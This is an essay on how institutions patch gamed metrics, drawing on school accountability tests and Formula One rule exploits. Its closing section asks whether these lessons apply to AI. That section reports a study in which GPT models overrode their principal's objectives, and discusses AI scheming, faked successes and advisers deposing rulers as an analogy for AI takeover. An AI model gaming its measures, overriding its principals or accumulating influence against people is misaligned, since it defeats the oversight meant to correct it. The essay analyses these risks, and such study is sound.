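The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, extended this sort of accountability to every state. Each state tested pupils every year and set its own pass mark. Schools had to raise the share of pupils who passed until it reached 100 percent in 2014, and those that fell behind faced increasingly severe penalties.

A school's pass rate changes only when a pupil crosses the pass mark. Raising the scores of five pupils just below the mark by two points each may lift the rate by several percentage points, while raising the scores of the 20 weakest pupils by ten points each has no effect on it if they still fail. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010) found that after the No Child Left Behind Act took effect, scores among Chicago fifth-graders rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The evidence for the strongest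 pupils was mixed. The two economists found the same pattern after a similar local reform in 1996.

This exploit comes from the formula that turns scores into a rating, so a better test would not remove it. From 2005 the federal government let some states change the formula to give schools credit for pupils' *growth*, or how much each pupil had improved since the previous year. Growth measures reward progress at every level, which removes most of the reason to concentrate on pupils near the line. But they use the same test, so they don't stop coaching. Inflated scores in one grade also raise the baseline for the next. If a fourth-grade teacher's coaching adds ten points to a class's scores, the fifth-grade teacher has to coach as hard just to show normal growth.

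Schools could also raise their results by getting rid of weak pupils. Federal rules later made schools count pupils as dropouts if they transferred to a school that doesn't award diplomas, according to Education Week (2011). This change blocks one way to remove pupils from the figures but leaves the incentive to do so.

### Lower stakes and movable pass marks

In 2015 the Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind. It kept annual tests but let states design their own ratings, and it required at least one measure of quality besides test scores and graduation rates. Many states chose the share of pupils who were chronically absent. Most penalties now applied only to the weakest schools.

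Score inflation seems to have continued under the weaker pressure. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP nationwide from 2009 to 2024, using only periods in which a state had not changed its test or its pass marks. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The paper cites earlier estimates of 0.08 for 26 states in 2003–05 and for four states in the 1990s. The discrepancy may have shrunk since then, although the earlier studies used different methods. Some of the discrepancy may not be inflation, because a state's test may fit what the state teaches better than NAEP does.

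A discrepancy of 0.05 every two years would reach 0.25 in a decade, about what third-graders in Tennessee gained in reading from smaller classes. But the two-year discrepancy is hard to detect in any one state because the typical error in a state's two-year change on NAEP is nearly as large, about 0.045. It becomes clear only after several rounds, and few state tests last that long. Across the whole period, only 64 percent of state tests kept a comparable scale from one NAEP round to the next. If each round were an independent draw, only about one test in ten would keep a comparable scale through five rounds. Replacing a test removes its accumulated inflation, but it also breaks the record needed to measure how fast inflation returns.

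reardon and colleagues found a use for inflated scores all the same. A statistical estimate that combined both tests had roughly half the error of NAEP alone, because state tests cover nearly every pupil and are therefore much more precise. An inflated proxy can still be informative if somebody has measured its usual bias.

States can also raise pass rates by lowering the pass mark. If half the pupils pass and officials lower the mark by a quarter of a standard deviation, about 60 percent will pass the next year with the same knowledge. New York lowered its pass marks in 2023, and Wisconsin and Oklahoma followed in 2024. Officials usually say such changes bring marks into line with a new test or new standards. That may be a fair reason, but the new pass rates are not comparable with the old ones. Federal statisticians check for such changes by working out which NAEP score corresponds to each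 state's pass mark. If that score falls while the test and its mark stay the same, the state's scores are rising faster than NAEP's.

### England's sequence of repairs

England has made a longer series of public fixes to what amounts to one school ranking. From 1992 the government published tables of secondary schools based on GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. The main figure was the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or better. Like the American pass rate, it rewarded schools for getting pupils over a single threshold, so many schools gave extra teaching to pupils on the border between a D and a C.

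| Exploit | Repair | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Easy vocational courses worth several GCSEs each | Each counts as one GCSE, with at most two per pupil, from 2014 | Redesign of the exchange rate |
| Entering pupils for the same exam repeatedly | Only the first attempt counts, from 2014 | Spot patch |
| Extra teaching for pupils between D and C | Progress 8 counts every grade, from 2016 | Redesign |
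| Short computing course taken by whole year groups | Course removed from the tables, from 2018 | Spot patch |
| Weak pupils leave the school's roll before the exams | Limit on very negative scores from 2018, and closer inspection from 2019 | Spot patches |

The vocational courses were the largest exploit. From 2004 thousands of other qualifications counted in the tables as equivalent to GCSEs, some of them to four or even six. Pupils took about 15,000 of these qualifications in 2004 and about 575,000 in 2010. The economist Alison Wolf, who reviewed vocational education for the government in 2011, argued that many of them did little for the young people who took them. Ministers then cut the list of approved qualifications from more than 3,000 to 125. In 2014, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs including English and mathematics fell from 59.2 to 53.4 percent. The rule about first attempts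 took effect in the same year, so the cut to vocational courses alone doesn't explain the fall.

This fix also penalized legitimate courses. Employers objected that an engineering diploma, which took up a large part of a pupil's week, now counted for one GCSE instead of five. Some schools had offered it for good reasons, but the new rule treated it like courses chosen for their points.

Progress 8, introduced in 2016, was the most thorough redesign. It adds up a pupil's grades in eight subjects, counting English and mathematics double, then subtracts the average total for pupils nationally who had similar results at the end of primary school, and divides by ten. A school's score is the average over its pupils. Improving by one grade in a subject that isn't counted double adds 0.1 to a pupil's score, whether the pupil moves from a D to a C or a G to an F, so the pass mark no longer matters.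 Schools also lose the advantage they used to get from having able pupils.

Three of the eight subjects in Progress 8 could be almost anything on the approved list. Schools began entering pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence, a course in using office software that a pupil could finish in a few days and in which high grades were common. A pupil who got an A in the licence instead of a C in another of those three subjects scored 0.2 higher, and a school that entered the whole year group could raise its own score by the same amount. More than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016. Progress 8 compares pupils with the national average, so the advantage would have vanished if every school had done the same, but a school that abstained would then have looked worse. The government dropped the licence from the tables for 2018. The fix took about two years, partly because pupils begin their courses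 long before the exams and schools expect notice of a change.

The average also gave schools a reason to lose pupils. Suppose a year group of 200 has an average of zero, and five of its pupils have stopped attending and score −4 each. If those five leave before the exams, the year group's average rises to about 0.1, the same gain as if every remaining pupil had improved by one grade in one subject. Schools can encourage such pupils to move elsewhere or be taught at home without formally excluding them, a practice called off-rolling in England. Ofsted, the school inspectorate, found that about 19,000 pupils left their school's roll between the last two years of compulsory secondary schooling in 2016–17, and about half of them did not reappear at another state school. Many had moved for ordinary reasons, and it isn't possible to tell from the figures alone which schools had pushed pupils out.

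The limit on negative scores reduced how much an absent pupil could lower a school's results, but did not remove the effect. FFT Education Datalab, a research group, suggested counting pupils in each school's results in proportion to the time they had spent there. A pupil who left after four of five years would count as four-fifths of a pupil in the first school's results. Schools would then gain little from moving such a pupil on, and nobody would have to prove why the pupil left.

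Progress 8 also depends on tests at the end of primary school. The government cancelled these in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, so it could not calculate the measure for 2025 or 2026. In November 2025, after a review of the curriculum, it announced that it would abandon the English Baccalaureate, a separate measure that rewarded schools for entering pupils in a fixed set of academic subjects. It also proposed a new version of Progress 8, with places for science and for a broader spread of other subjects. The new version would change which subjects schools gain from offering, but it would not address coaching within a subject, and its new subject categories may create new loopholes.

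### Tests that audit themselves

Most of these repairs changed the formula or the list of accepted exams. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) called for changes to the tests themselves, along with attainable targets, several measures instead of one, and a renewed role for professional judgment. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed a *self-monitoring assessment*. Most of its questions would resemble those of earlier years, and the rest, called audit questions, would test the same material in forms teachers could not predict.

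For example, suppose a test has 45 familiar questions and 15 audit questions. Over three years, a school's pupils improve by 20 percentage points on the familiar questions and by 5 on the audit questions. The reported score rises by about 16 points, but the audit results suggest that only about 5 of those points reflect learning that would carry over to another test. Unlike NAEP, audit questions can give a result for each school every year, on the subject the state teaches.

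Auditing test scores with unfamiliar questions has limits. In a school with 100 pupils in the year group, chance could shift the difference between regular and audit scores by several points, so the audit would reveal a discrepancy of 15 points but not one of 3. Unfamiliar questions are also harder at first for everyone, so the audit needs a baseline from schools under little pressure. Once schools have seen an audit question, they can coach pupils for it, so the designers have to keep writing new ones that schools can't predict.

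Koretz and his colleagues tried audit questions in New York State's mathematics tests in three grades. The results were consistent with score inflation, although the questions were not ideal. Few officials have taken up the idea. Koretz said in 2020 that this and similar redesigns "have not affected practice", in a remark reproduced by Nonpartisan Education Review, which is critical of his work. States have little to gain politically from publishing estimates of how much their own results overstate learning.

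Another redesign, by the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal, pays teachers according to how their pupils rank against similar pupils elsewhere. Ranking doesn't need a scale that stays constant from year to year, so officials could write a different test every time and leave teachers no earlier version to coach from. In a randomized trial in 216 schools in western China, this scheme raised achievement more than two simpler ones did, and pupils at all levels of the class gained. The trial did not test whether constantly changing the test prevents coaching over many years.

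Klein and colleagues suggested using separate measures for judging pupils and for judging schools. Outside staff could judge a school by testing a sample of its pupils, much as NAEP does for a state. The school's figure would then be hard to inflate. Parents would still want individual results, though, and any individual exam that matters enough will attract coaching.

### Learning that survives the audit

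Several studies have found real improvement even where scores were inflated. The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had their own accountability systems with states that No Child Left Behind forced to start one. They used scores from NAEP, a national test, so coaching for the state tests can't easily explain the results. By 2007 the Act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to the 59th percentile. It also raised eighth-grade mathematics scores somewhat, mostly among low achievers, but did not improve fourth-grade reading.

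In 2011 a panel of the US National Academies estimated a smaller effect, with school accountability raising scores on outside tests by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, as Education Week reported. The panel looked at several kinds of programme together, while Dee and Jacob looked at one. Both estimates are positive and much smaller than the gains that states were announcing.

Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* describes Chicago, the first large urban district to adopt a comprehensive accountability system. Jacob found that scores rose sharply on the district's test but not on a state test with lower stakes. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies.

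The closest thing to an experiment in removing a measure took place in Wales, which stopped publishing school tables in 2001 while England kept them. Simon Burgess and two colleagues found that Welsh pupils' GCSE results then fell behind those of English pupils by nearly two grades per pupil, added up over all subjects. The effect was weakest in the best schools. Part of the gap could reflect English schools' greater incentive to choose easy qualifications, because the study measured exam results in years when vocational equivalents were spreading.

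David Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils into adulthood. In high schools at risk of the lowest rating, pupils scored higher in mathematics, were more likely to attend a four-year college and earned slightly more at 25. Schools close to a higher rating exploited an exemption in the rules by classifying more low-scoring pupils as having special needs, which kept their scores out of the rating. These pupils later had less education and lower earnings.

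## Formula One's technical rules and the teams that exploit them

Formula One's rule-writers expect exploitation from the start, whereas the officials who ran school tables and emissions tests usually learned of an exploit years after it began. Formula One is a world championship for racing cars that the teams design themselves. Its governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), limits those designs to control speed, danger and cost and to keep the racing close. The target is a car that stays within the intended limits whenever it runs, and the proxy is a set of inspections. A team exploits the proxy by building a car that passes inspection but exceeds the intended limits on the track.

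### How the FIA writes and repairs its rules

The FIA's *Section C* (2026), the technical regulations for the 2026 season, runs to more than 250 pages and specifies details as small as the minimum weight of a piston. Some articles look like fixes for particular exploits. One forbids any device meant to change the temperature of the fuel-flow meter, and another forbids storing fuel downstream of the meter.

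A team or engine maker that is unsure about an idea can ask the FIA for a clarification, but it has to send a full description and its own opinion of the design's possible long-term effects. The FIA also issues technical directives, letters that tell all teams during the season how it will interpret or check a rule. If a team thinks a rival's car is illegal, it can protest to the stewards, the officials who judge each event, and then appeal to an FIA court.

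Three general provisions help the FIA respond quickly. It may add or change load tests for any bodywork that it suspects of moving while the car is running. Teams must show through physical inspection that a car's design complies, and they generally can't rely on software checks to show that mechanical parts do. If the FIA accepts a new technology that the rules don't cover, it does so only until the end of that season and may then ban it.

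Since 2021 a cost cap has limited each team's yearly spending, and the most successful teams get the least wind-tunnel time. Both rules restrict how hard a team can search for an advantage, much as Skalse and colleagues recommended limiting optimization. The cap also makes rule changes harder on teams, because a team that has to scrap a wing must pay for the new one out of a fixed budget.

### A ride height that officials could measure only in the pits

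In the late 1970s, teams shaped the underside of their cars so that fast-moving air beneath created low pressure and sucked the cars onto the road. Sliding skirts along the sides sealed in the low pressure. For 1981 the authorities banned these skirts and required a six-centimetre gap between the bodywork and the ground, but officials could check the gap only when the car was standing still.

Gordon Murray, Brabham's designer, fitted the team's cars with a suspension that used gas and fluid. At speed, air pressed the car down and the suspension let it sink. The car rose again slowly as it returned to the pits, where it passed the ground-clearance check. Nelson Piquet won the Argentine Grand Prix with this suspension by 26 seconds in April 1981, and won that year's title by one point. Other teams soon fitted their own systems, some of which the driver controlled with a switch.

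The authorities dropped the clearance rule for 1982. They then redesigned the rules to require a flat floor between the wheels from 1983, almost two years after Piquet's win. A floor has the same shape in the pits and on the track, and a flat one produces much less suction, so teams had less to gain from running low.

### The double diffuser

The diffuser is the upward-sloping end of a car's floor, which speeds up the air underneath. For 2009 the FIA made it smaller to reduce downforce (the air pressure that pushes cars onto the road) and make overtaking easier. The rules also barred holes in the floor that were visible from below. But the floor had two levels, and Brawn, Toyota and Williams put openings in the vertical step between them, so the openings were not visible from directly below. Air passed through them into a second diffuser above the first.

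Rivals protested at the opening race in Australia. The stewards rejected the protests, and in mid-April the FIA's appeal court ruled the design legal. Every other team then had to copy it. The teams agreed to ban it from 2011, by which time cars had raced with it for two seasons, or 36 races.

Jenson Button, driving for Brawn, won six of the first seven races of 2009 and the championship. His results overstate the diffuser's value, because Toyota and Williams also had one and won no races that year. Ross Brawn, who ran Button's team, said that he proposed tighter wording for the rules in 2008, without revealing what his engineers had found, and that the other teams rejected it. If so, the FIA could have closed the loophole before anyone raced with the diffuser.

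### Wings that bend

The FIA's repeated fixes for flexible wings are the best evidence against its ability to keep pace with teams. A wing that bends backwards at speed gives a car downforce in corners and less drag on the straights. Maher (2025), in *Explained*, describes this balance as the purpose of "flexi-wings". The rules require bodywork to be rigid and immobile, but every wing bends a little, so the FIA has to define "rigid" by a test in which officials push or pull on a stationary wing and measure how far it moves. A part that passes counts as compliant for the movement tested, so teams have an incentive to use the whole allowance.

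Suppose a test allows a wing to move 10 millimetres under a load of 1,000 newtons, about the weight of 100 kilograms, and the wing behaves like a simple spring. If the air pushes on it with 3,000 newtons at full speed, it will move 30 millimetres and still be legal. A cleverer team would build a wing that is stiff up to the test load and soft beyond it. The rules now prohibit this by requiring the wing to move roughly in proportion to the load, up to the highest load it experiences on track.

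In August 2010, after photographs showed the tips of Red Bull's front wing running close to the ground, the FIA doubled the test load. Red Bull also passed the new test. A later directive dealt with a different gap. F1i's *The FIA inflexible on front wing stiffness* explains that officials had been loading only the outer part of the wing, and the rules did not require similar tests elsewhere. In May 2021 Lewis Hamilton, then a Mercedes driver, claimed that Red Bull was gaining at least three tenths of a second a lap from a bending rear wing. He had an interest in making that claim, but five weeks later the FIA introduced harder rear-wing tests and used on-board cameras to watch 12 markings on each wing.

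In September 2024, footage from the Azerbaijan Grand Prix showed the slot between the two parts of McLaren's rear wing opening slightly at speed, though the wing had passed every test. McLaren agreed within a week to change it, and the FIA wrote a new test for 2025, which limited the opening to 2 millimetres when officials hung 75 kilograms on either end of the wing. The FIA's *Staying ahead of the curve* (2025) reports that cameras at the first race of 2025, in Australia, showed that the test was too lenient, and that the FIA cut the limit to 0.75 millimetres a week later in China and to 0.5 at the next race, in Japan.

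The FIA took much longer to tighten its front-wing tests. According to Speedcafe, it had told teams since at least 2022 that it planned no more of them. It put cameras on every car's front wing from the Belgian Grand Prix in July 2024 and decided late that year that the tests were too weak. It then delayed stricter tests until the Spanish Grand Prix in June 2025 so that teams would not have to scrap wings they had already built.

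| Front-wing test | Limit to May 2025 | Limit from June 2025 | Limit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg on both sides | 15 mm | 10 mm | 15 mm |
| 100 kg on one side | 20 mm | 15 mm | 20 mm |
| 6 kg on the flap | 5 mm | 3 mm | 10 mm |

McLaren, the strongest team before the change, won in Spain and later won both titles. Hamilton complained that weekend that the wings still bent, only less, and that every team had paid for new ones. The change may have reduced the bending by a third or more while having little effect on the order of the cars.

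The limits on wing flex are looser for 2026, although the new cars are a different shape and officials apply the loads in different places. Drivers can now legally flatten their wings on the straights, and the FIA had predicted that this would make flexible parts less appealing. The change removed much of the reason to bend a wing, which fifteen years of stiffer tests had not done, and the FIA then had less need for a strict test.

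### An engine measured cold and run hot

An engine's compression ratio is the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom divided by the volume when it is at the top. A higher ratio gets more work out of the same fuel. For 2026 the FIA lowered the maximum from 18:1 to 16:1, partly to help new engine makers such as Audi, and kept measuring the ratio with the engine at ambient temperature.

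*2027'de sıkıştırma oranı anlık ölçülecek, Mercedes için kötü haber olabilir mi?* (Şengül, 2026) dates the start of the dispute to 19 December 2025. By then, rivals were alleging that Mercedes and Red Bull could get back to a compression ratio of 18:1 once their engines were hot. According to F1i's *Status quo*, the rivals had heard about it from engineers who changed employers. Early accounts described parts that expanded with heat, while later ones described a tiny extra chamber in Mercedes' cylinder head, joined to the cylinder by a narrow passage. The chamber counts as part of the cylinder's volume when the engine is cold and still, but the passage is too narrow for the chamber to fill when the engine runs, so the gas has less room and the real ratio rises.

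Each of the six cylinders sweeps about 267 cubic centimetres. At a compression ratio of 16:1, the space left above the piston is 267/15, or 17.8 cubic centimetres, and at 18:1 it is 267/17, or 15.7. A chamber of about two cubic centimetres, less than half a teaspoon, would therefore be enough to account for the difference.

Nobody outside the companies has confirmed what the design gained, or that it reached 18:1. Italpassion, a motoring site, reported unattributed estimates of two to three tenths of a second a lap, or more than ten horsepower. Over a 60-lap race, that would be 12 to 18 seconds. The horsepower figure is at least plausible. The rules cap the energy in the fuel at 3,000 megajoules an hour, so at full power an engine can gain only by using fuel more efficiently. By the textbook formula for an ideal engine, going from 16:1 to 18:1 raises efficiency by roughly 3 percent, which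 is about 14 horsepower for an engine of 400 kilowatts. Real engines would gain less.

The FIA at first defended its test. PlanetF1's *F1 2026 engine 'loophole' claims* reported that the FIA acknowledged that heat can change an engine's dimensions, but said the rules did not require a hot measurement. Ferrari, Honda and Audi kept pressing. FIA officials and the engine makers then worked out how to measure the change in the compression ratio with heat, and in February 2026 the FIA proposed a test at 130 °C from 1 August. AP's *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026) reported the compromise announced on 28 February: engines would have to meet the limit both cold and at 130 °C from 1 June, and only when hot from 2027. Seven races were scheduled before June.

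The compromise gave Mercedes' rivals an earlier date. Its double test suited Mercedes, because an engine's ratio normally falls slightly as it warms up, and Autosport pointed out that a rival could pass a hot-only test at 130 °C and exceed 16:1 when cooler. The plan for 2027 brings that possibility back, though the gain should be smaller because engines race hot. The June date was also practical. As *F1 compression ratio saga* (2026) explains, each car has three engines for 24 races, so a maker that needed to change its design could do so in its second engine, due at about the eighth race.

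The hot test then found nothing abnormal. The engines may have complied, but Nugnes (2026), in *Nel 2027 niente doppia camera Mercedes?*, reports that officials let the cylinder head cool before measuring it because they had no instruments for working on a hot engine without burning themselves. He also reports that the FIA and the makers had agreed an unpublished tolerance, which allowed a ratio of up to 16.7:1. By the same arithmetic as before, that leaves room for a chamber of about 0.8 cubic centimetres, or roughly a third of the alleged gain. Both details come from Motorsport.com's reporting, and the FIA has not confirmed them.

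Mercedes' Kimi Antonelli won the 2026 drivers' championship. TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) covers a theory that he built his lead before June, while the loophole was open. The fan-run site rightly points out that circuits, upgrades, tyres or rivals' progress could also explain a change in results, and that nobody has found Mercedes in breach of the rules.

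The dispute ended without a penalty or a verdict, and the fix may not be complete. Nugnes reports a deal to put a sensor inside the cylinder in 2027, which would measure the ratio while the engine runs and make the extra chamber useless. That would be the same kind of redesign as the European road test for cars. But Gazzetta.gr's *Η FIA βάζει τέλος στα «τρικ» των κινητήρων Mercedes και Red Bull* (2026) notes that the FIA has not announced the deal and that the rules it published on 19 October still restrict such sensors.

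### Why the FIA roughly keeps up

| Exploit | First known use in a race | Closed by | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension that lowers the car | April 1981 | Flat floors, 1983 | Almost 2 years |
| Double diffuser | March 2009 | Ban for 2011 | 36 races |
| Bending rear wing | May 2021 | Harder tests, June 2021 | 5 weeks |
| Opening slot in rear wing | September 2024 | Third limit, April 2025 | 7 months |
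| Bending front wing | July 2024 or earlier | Lower limits, June 2025 | At least 10 months |
| Hot compression ratio | March 2026 | Hot test, June 2026, if it works | At least 12 weeks |

Some of these periods are long, but winter accounts for part of them, and the FIA deliberately let several exploits continue. It could act quickly when it wanted to. In 2025 it introduced a second rear-wing limit one week after the first, and Autosport's *What's changed with F1's new rear wing deflection tests* describes another test that the FIA announced on the eve of a British Grand Prix with immediate effect.

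Having few optimizers to police helps Formula One's officials most. In 2026 there were 11 teams and five engine makers, and all the cars were in one place on race weekends. Officials can put every car on a measuring rig and scan it against the team's computer drawings. They often test wings between qualifying and the race, when teams can't change the car, so a team can't fit a stiff wing for the test and a soft one for the race. This rules out Volkswagen's trick of running differently during tests, at least for parts that behave the same way on the rig as on the track.

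Rival teams do much of the work of detecting exploits. They have photographs, timing data and engineers who know what to look for, and they lose prize money and championships if a competitor's exploit goes unnoticed. Drivers of polluting cars had no such reason to complain. Engineers also take what they know with them when they change teams, and the FIA requires teams to tell their staff about its hotline for reporting breaches. The FIA also recruits from the teams. Charlie Whiting, its leading technical official for decades, had been chief mechanic at Brabham when the team ran its sinking car in 1981, and Nikolas Tombazis, who oversees the current rules, designed cars at Ferrari.

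Complaints are of limited use without evidence, though. In 2019 rivals suspected that Ferrari's engine was getting round the limit on fuel flow. The FIA investigated and in 2020 announced a confidential settlement. It later said it was not fully satisfied that the engine had always been legal, but doubted it could prove a breach.

The FIA closes gaps in its rules more slowly when the companies exploiting them have a vote. It can tighten a wing test by itself, but it needs the engine makers' approval before making substantive changes to the engine rules. *FIA announces clampdown on compression ratio tests from June 2026* reports that the five makers unanimously approved the compression-ratio compromise in an electronic vote. Mercedes therefore helped decide when and how the FIA would close a gap that Mercedes was believed to be using. The makers agreed ten weeks after the first public reports,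 and the hot test began three months later.

The low stakes of delay also matter. If the FIA takes a year to stop a wing from bending, the wrong car may win some races. The FIA reserves its fastest procedure, changing the rules without notice, for safety problems, where waiting would do real damage.

### Exploits that people admire

It is unclear whether Formula One wants teams to exploit its rules less often. Many fans regard Murray's suspension and the double diffuser as brilliant engineering, and teams use their ability to find such designs to attract sponsors and recruits. Nugnes recalls that when news of Mercedes' extra chamber came out, some people called it ingenious and others wanted it banned. The two groups could agree on the facts about the engine and still disagree about whether the target was a 16:1 ratio on the track or a contest to do the most within the written rules.

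The provision on new technologies limits how long a team can use one. In 2020 Mercedes introduced a steering wheel that the driver could pull towards him to change the angle of the front wheels. The FIA accepted it for that season and banned it for the next, so Mercedes benefited for a year and its rivals did not have to pay to develop their own. The reported plan for 2027 has a similar aim. According to Nugnes, the FIA treated the extra chamber as legal after much hesitation, and now wants to remove it mainly to spare the other engine makers the expense of copying it.

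## Whether lessons from human rule-makers carry over to AI

Carmakers, schools and racing teams each gamed a proxy for decades while officials repaired it. The table compares the three fields on features that could also matter for AI systems.

| | Car emissions | School accountability | Formula One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of optimizers | Dozens of manufacturers | Thousands of schools | 11 teams and five engine makers |
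| Who detects exploits | Outside researchers, later regulators too | Researchers who compare tests | Rival teams and the FIA |
| Patch cycle | About eight years for Volkswagen's software | Two years for the computing course, ten for vocational courses | Five weeks to two years |
| How long a repair held | Road test: nine years so far. Fuel test: under four | About three years after one district changed its test | About three years for the 2021 rear-wing tests |
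| Whether a redesign was possible | Yes, with portable instruments | Yes, but officials rarely redesigned the tests themselves | Yes, but engine makers must approve changes to engine rules |

The three cases show that a redesign can hold for years against companies with strong incentives to beat it, and that officials can leave a promising redesign unused because it would embarrass them. Three cases are too few to show what makes repair fast. Formula One's shorter patch cycles could come from having few optimizers, rivals that watch each other, or central inspections.

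The table also leaves out every exploit that nobody found. Someone filling in the emissions column at the start of 2014 would have listed the truck engines of 1998 and probably concluded that American regulators had dealt with defeat devices, although Volkswagen had been selling cars with them for about five years. Missing exploits can also make poor detection look good. Suppose one field finds 60 of its 100 exploits and takes two years on average to close them, while another finds only the 20 most obvious and closes them in one year. The second field's record would show fewer exploits and a shorter patch cycle.

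The record also omits successes. A company that never cheated because it expected to be caught leaves no trace, and people study emissions and school tests partly because they went wrong so publicly. Nobody can tell from the record which omission is larger.

### Agents who know more than the people they serve

In all three fields, people were policing other people. Volkswagen's engineers knew more about their software than any official did, but they were not more intelligent than the officials. To understand what happens when the optimizer is more capable, several writers have turned to economics, where a *principal* delegates work to an *agent* whose effort or knowledge the principal can't fully observe. For example, patients delegate to surgeons, and shareholders delegate to chief executives.

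An agent with hidden information can often earn more than the job requires, and economists call the excess an *agency rent*. Suppose effort costs the agent $c$ and raises the chance of a visible success from $p_L$ to $p_H$. If the principal can pay a bonus for success but can't fine the agent for failure, the smallest bonus that makes effort worthwhile is

$$w = \frac{c}{p_H - p_L}, \quad \text{which leaves the agent a rent of} \quad p_H w - c = \frac{p_L\,c}{p_H - p_L}.$$

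If effort costs 10 and raises the chance of success from 30 to 80 percent, the bonus is 20. The agent expects to receive 16, so the rent is 6. Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes the agent calculates perfectly.

The economist Robin Hanson based his reply to Christiano's 2019 essay on this feature of the models. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argued that losses to agents should grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people who delegate twice as much lose about twice as much and still gain overall. He said economists have found that many things make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily, but have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubted that the child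 would do better with stupid ones. He wrote that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

Hanson's own list gives AI developers some reason to worry, though. Copies of one model can coordinate easily, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, and people often can't follow what a model is doing. But a developer can replace an AI agent more easily than a firm can replace a star employee, and competition between interchangeable agents pushes rents down.

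Christiano replied that his scenario did not require enormous agency rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer and more influential, and the danger would come later, if they used that influence against people. He compared it to the rise of China, which in his view makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. On this view, the loss on each task can stay modest while people's share of influence over the future shrinks, and tracking the harm from each exploit would miss that decline.

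### What the economic models leave out

Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, though not which one it will take. Exploits often break this assumption. In the example above, suppose the agent can also fake a success at a cost of 1, which the principal has never considered and which does the principal 100 units of damage. Faking earns the agent 20 − 1 = 19, compared with 6 for honest work. The bonus that was best for the actions the principal knew about now leads the agent to choose the most harmful one.

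The microeconomist Daniel Garrett made the same point about a hypothetical AI system rewarded for cutting carbon dioxide, which might do so through a chemical reaction that kills everyone. He thought the result followed so directly from the principal's ignorance that economists had little reason to study it. He also warned against reading the literature as proof that such incentives can't arise. Hanson countered that real employers often don't know what their employees might do. He argued that if models without such ignorance explained real cases badly, economists would have had good reason to publish better ones.

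Few principal-agent models make the agent more intelligent than the principal. A search that included asking several contract theorists found two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson said that such models exist and don't show much larger rents. When a commenter asked which ones he meant, he suggested a literature search and then linked three papers. The commenter replied that in all three the agent was the weaker reasoner or the two were equally limited.

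The models also assume that somebody enforces the contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong responded to the example of the young monarch with real cases. Richard III was "protector" of the young Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study settings where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless we also know how often advisers deposed adults. If the rates were similar, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser would seem to matter less.

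The economic literature gives little evidence either way on whether patching fails against a more capable optimizer, but researchers still find its concepts useful. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies agency theory and the law of agency to AI systems that act for people. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists who design incentives already had terms for several forms of AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals.

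Experiments can provide evidence that theoretical models leave out. A comment under Hanson's essay reports a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted more to changes in who had what information, while the more capable GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are now old, and the result doesn't establish a trend.

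### Rules, standards and the tax code

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a misaligned AI system to a party to a contract that doesn't cover every situation. Human contracts usually have such gaps, and courts and shared customs fill many of them. Nothing similar fills the gaps in an AI system's reward function unless its designers build it in.

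Lawmakers can anticipate gaps by choosing between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defined the difference by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply.

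As an invented example of a frequently used metric, suppose a rule costs \$1 million to write and \$10 per case to apply, while a standard costs \$100,000 to write and \$1,000 per case to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after about 900 cases. If an AI judge can apply the standard for 10 cents per case and check the rule for 1 cent, the standard stays cheaper for the first 10 million cases. Gaming favours the standard further, since each exploit may force the lawmaker to pay for a new rule.

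Tax law has used both specific rules and broad standards. When a specific rule blocks one way of avoiding tax, taxpayers tend to move to the nearest unblocked strategy, and governments have never managed to write enough targeted rules to stop every abuse. Many have added a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a standard despite its name. It lets the authorities cancel a tax saving when an arrangement follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose.

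Canada has had a general rule against tax avoidance since 1988, and a dispute over company losses shows how it differs from specific rules. Canadian law restricted the use of a company's old tax losses after somebody acquired control of it, which generally meant a majority of the votes. In 2008 an investor took most of the value of a company with large unused losses and a strong say in its decisions, but stayed below half the votes. Five years later, in 2013, Parliament added a specific rule for anyone who acquires more than 75 percent of a company's value without control. The Supreme Court disallowed the original deductions under the general rule in May 2023, 15 years after the deal. The general rule took longer, but it covered an exploit that no specific rule covered at the time of the deal.

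Between 2005 and 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada decided six cases under the general rule, and the government won four. That is a respectable record, but it covers only the hard cases that reached the Court, so we can't tell from it how many schemes the rule discouraged.

The standard also had to be revised. Loutinsky (2021), in *Gladwellian Taxation*, traces four versions of the Canadian rule and notes that such rules are flexible but depend on how judges interpret them. In 2024 Parliament widened the rule and added a penalty.

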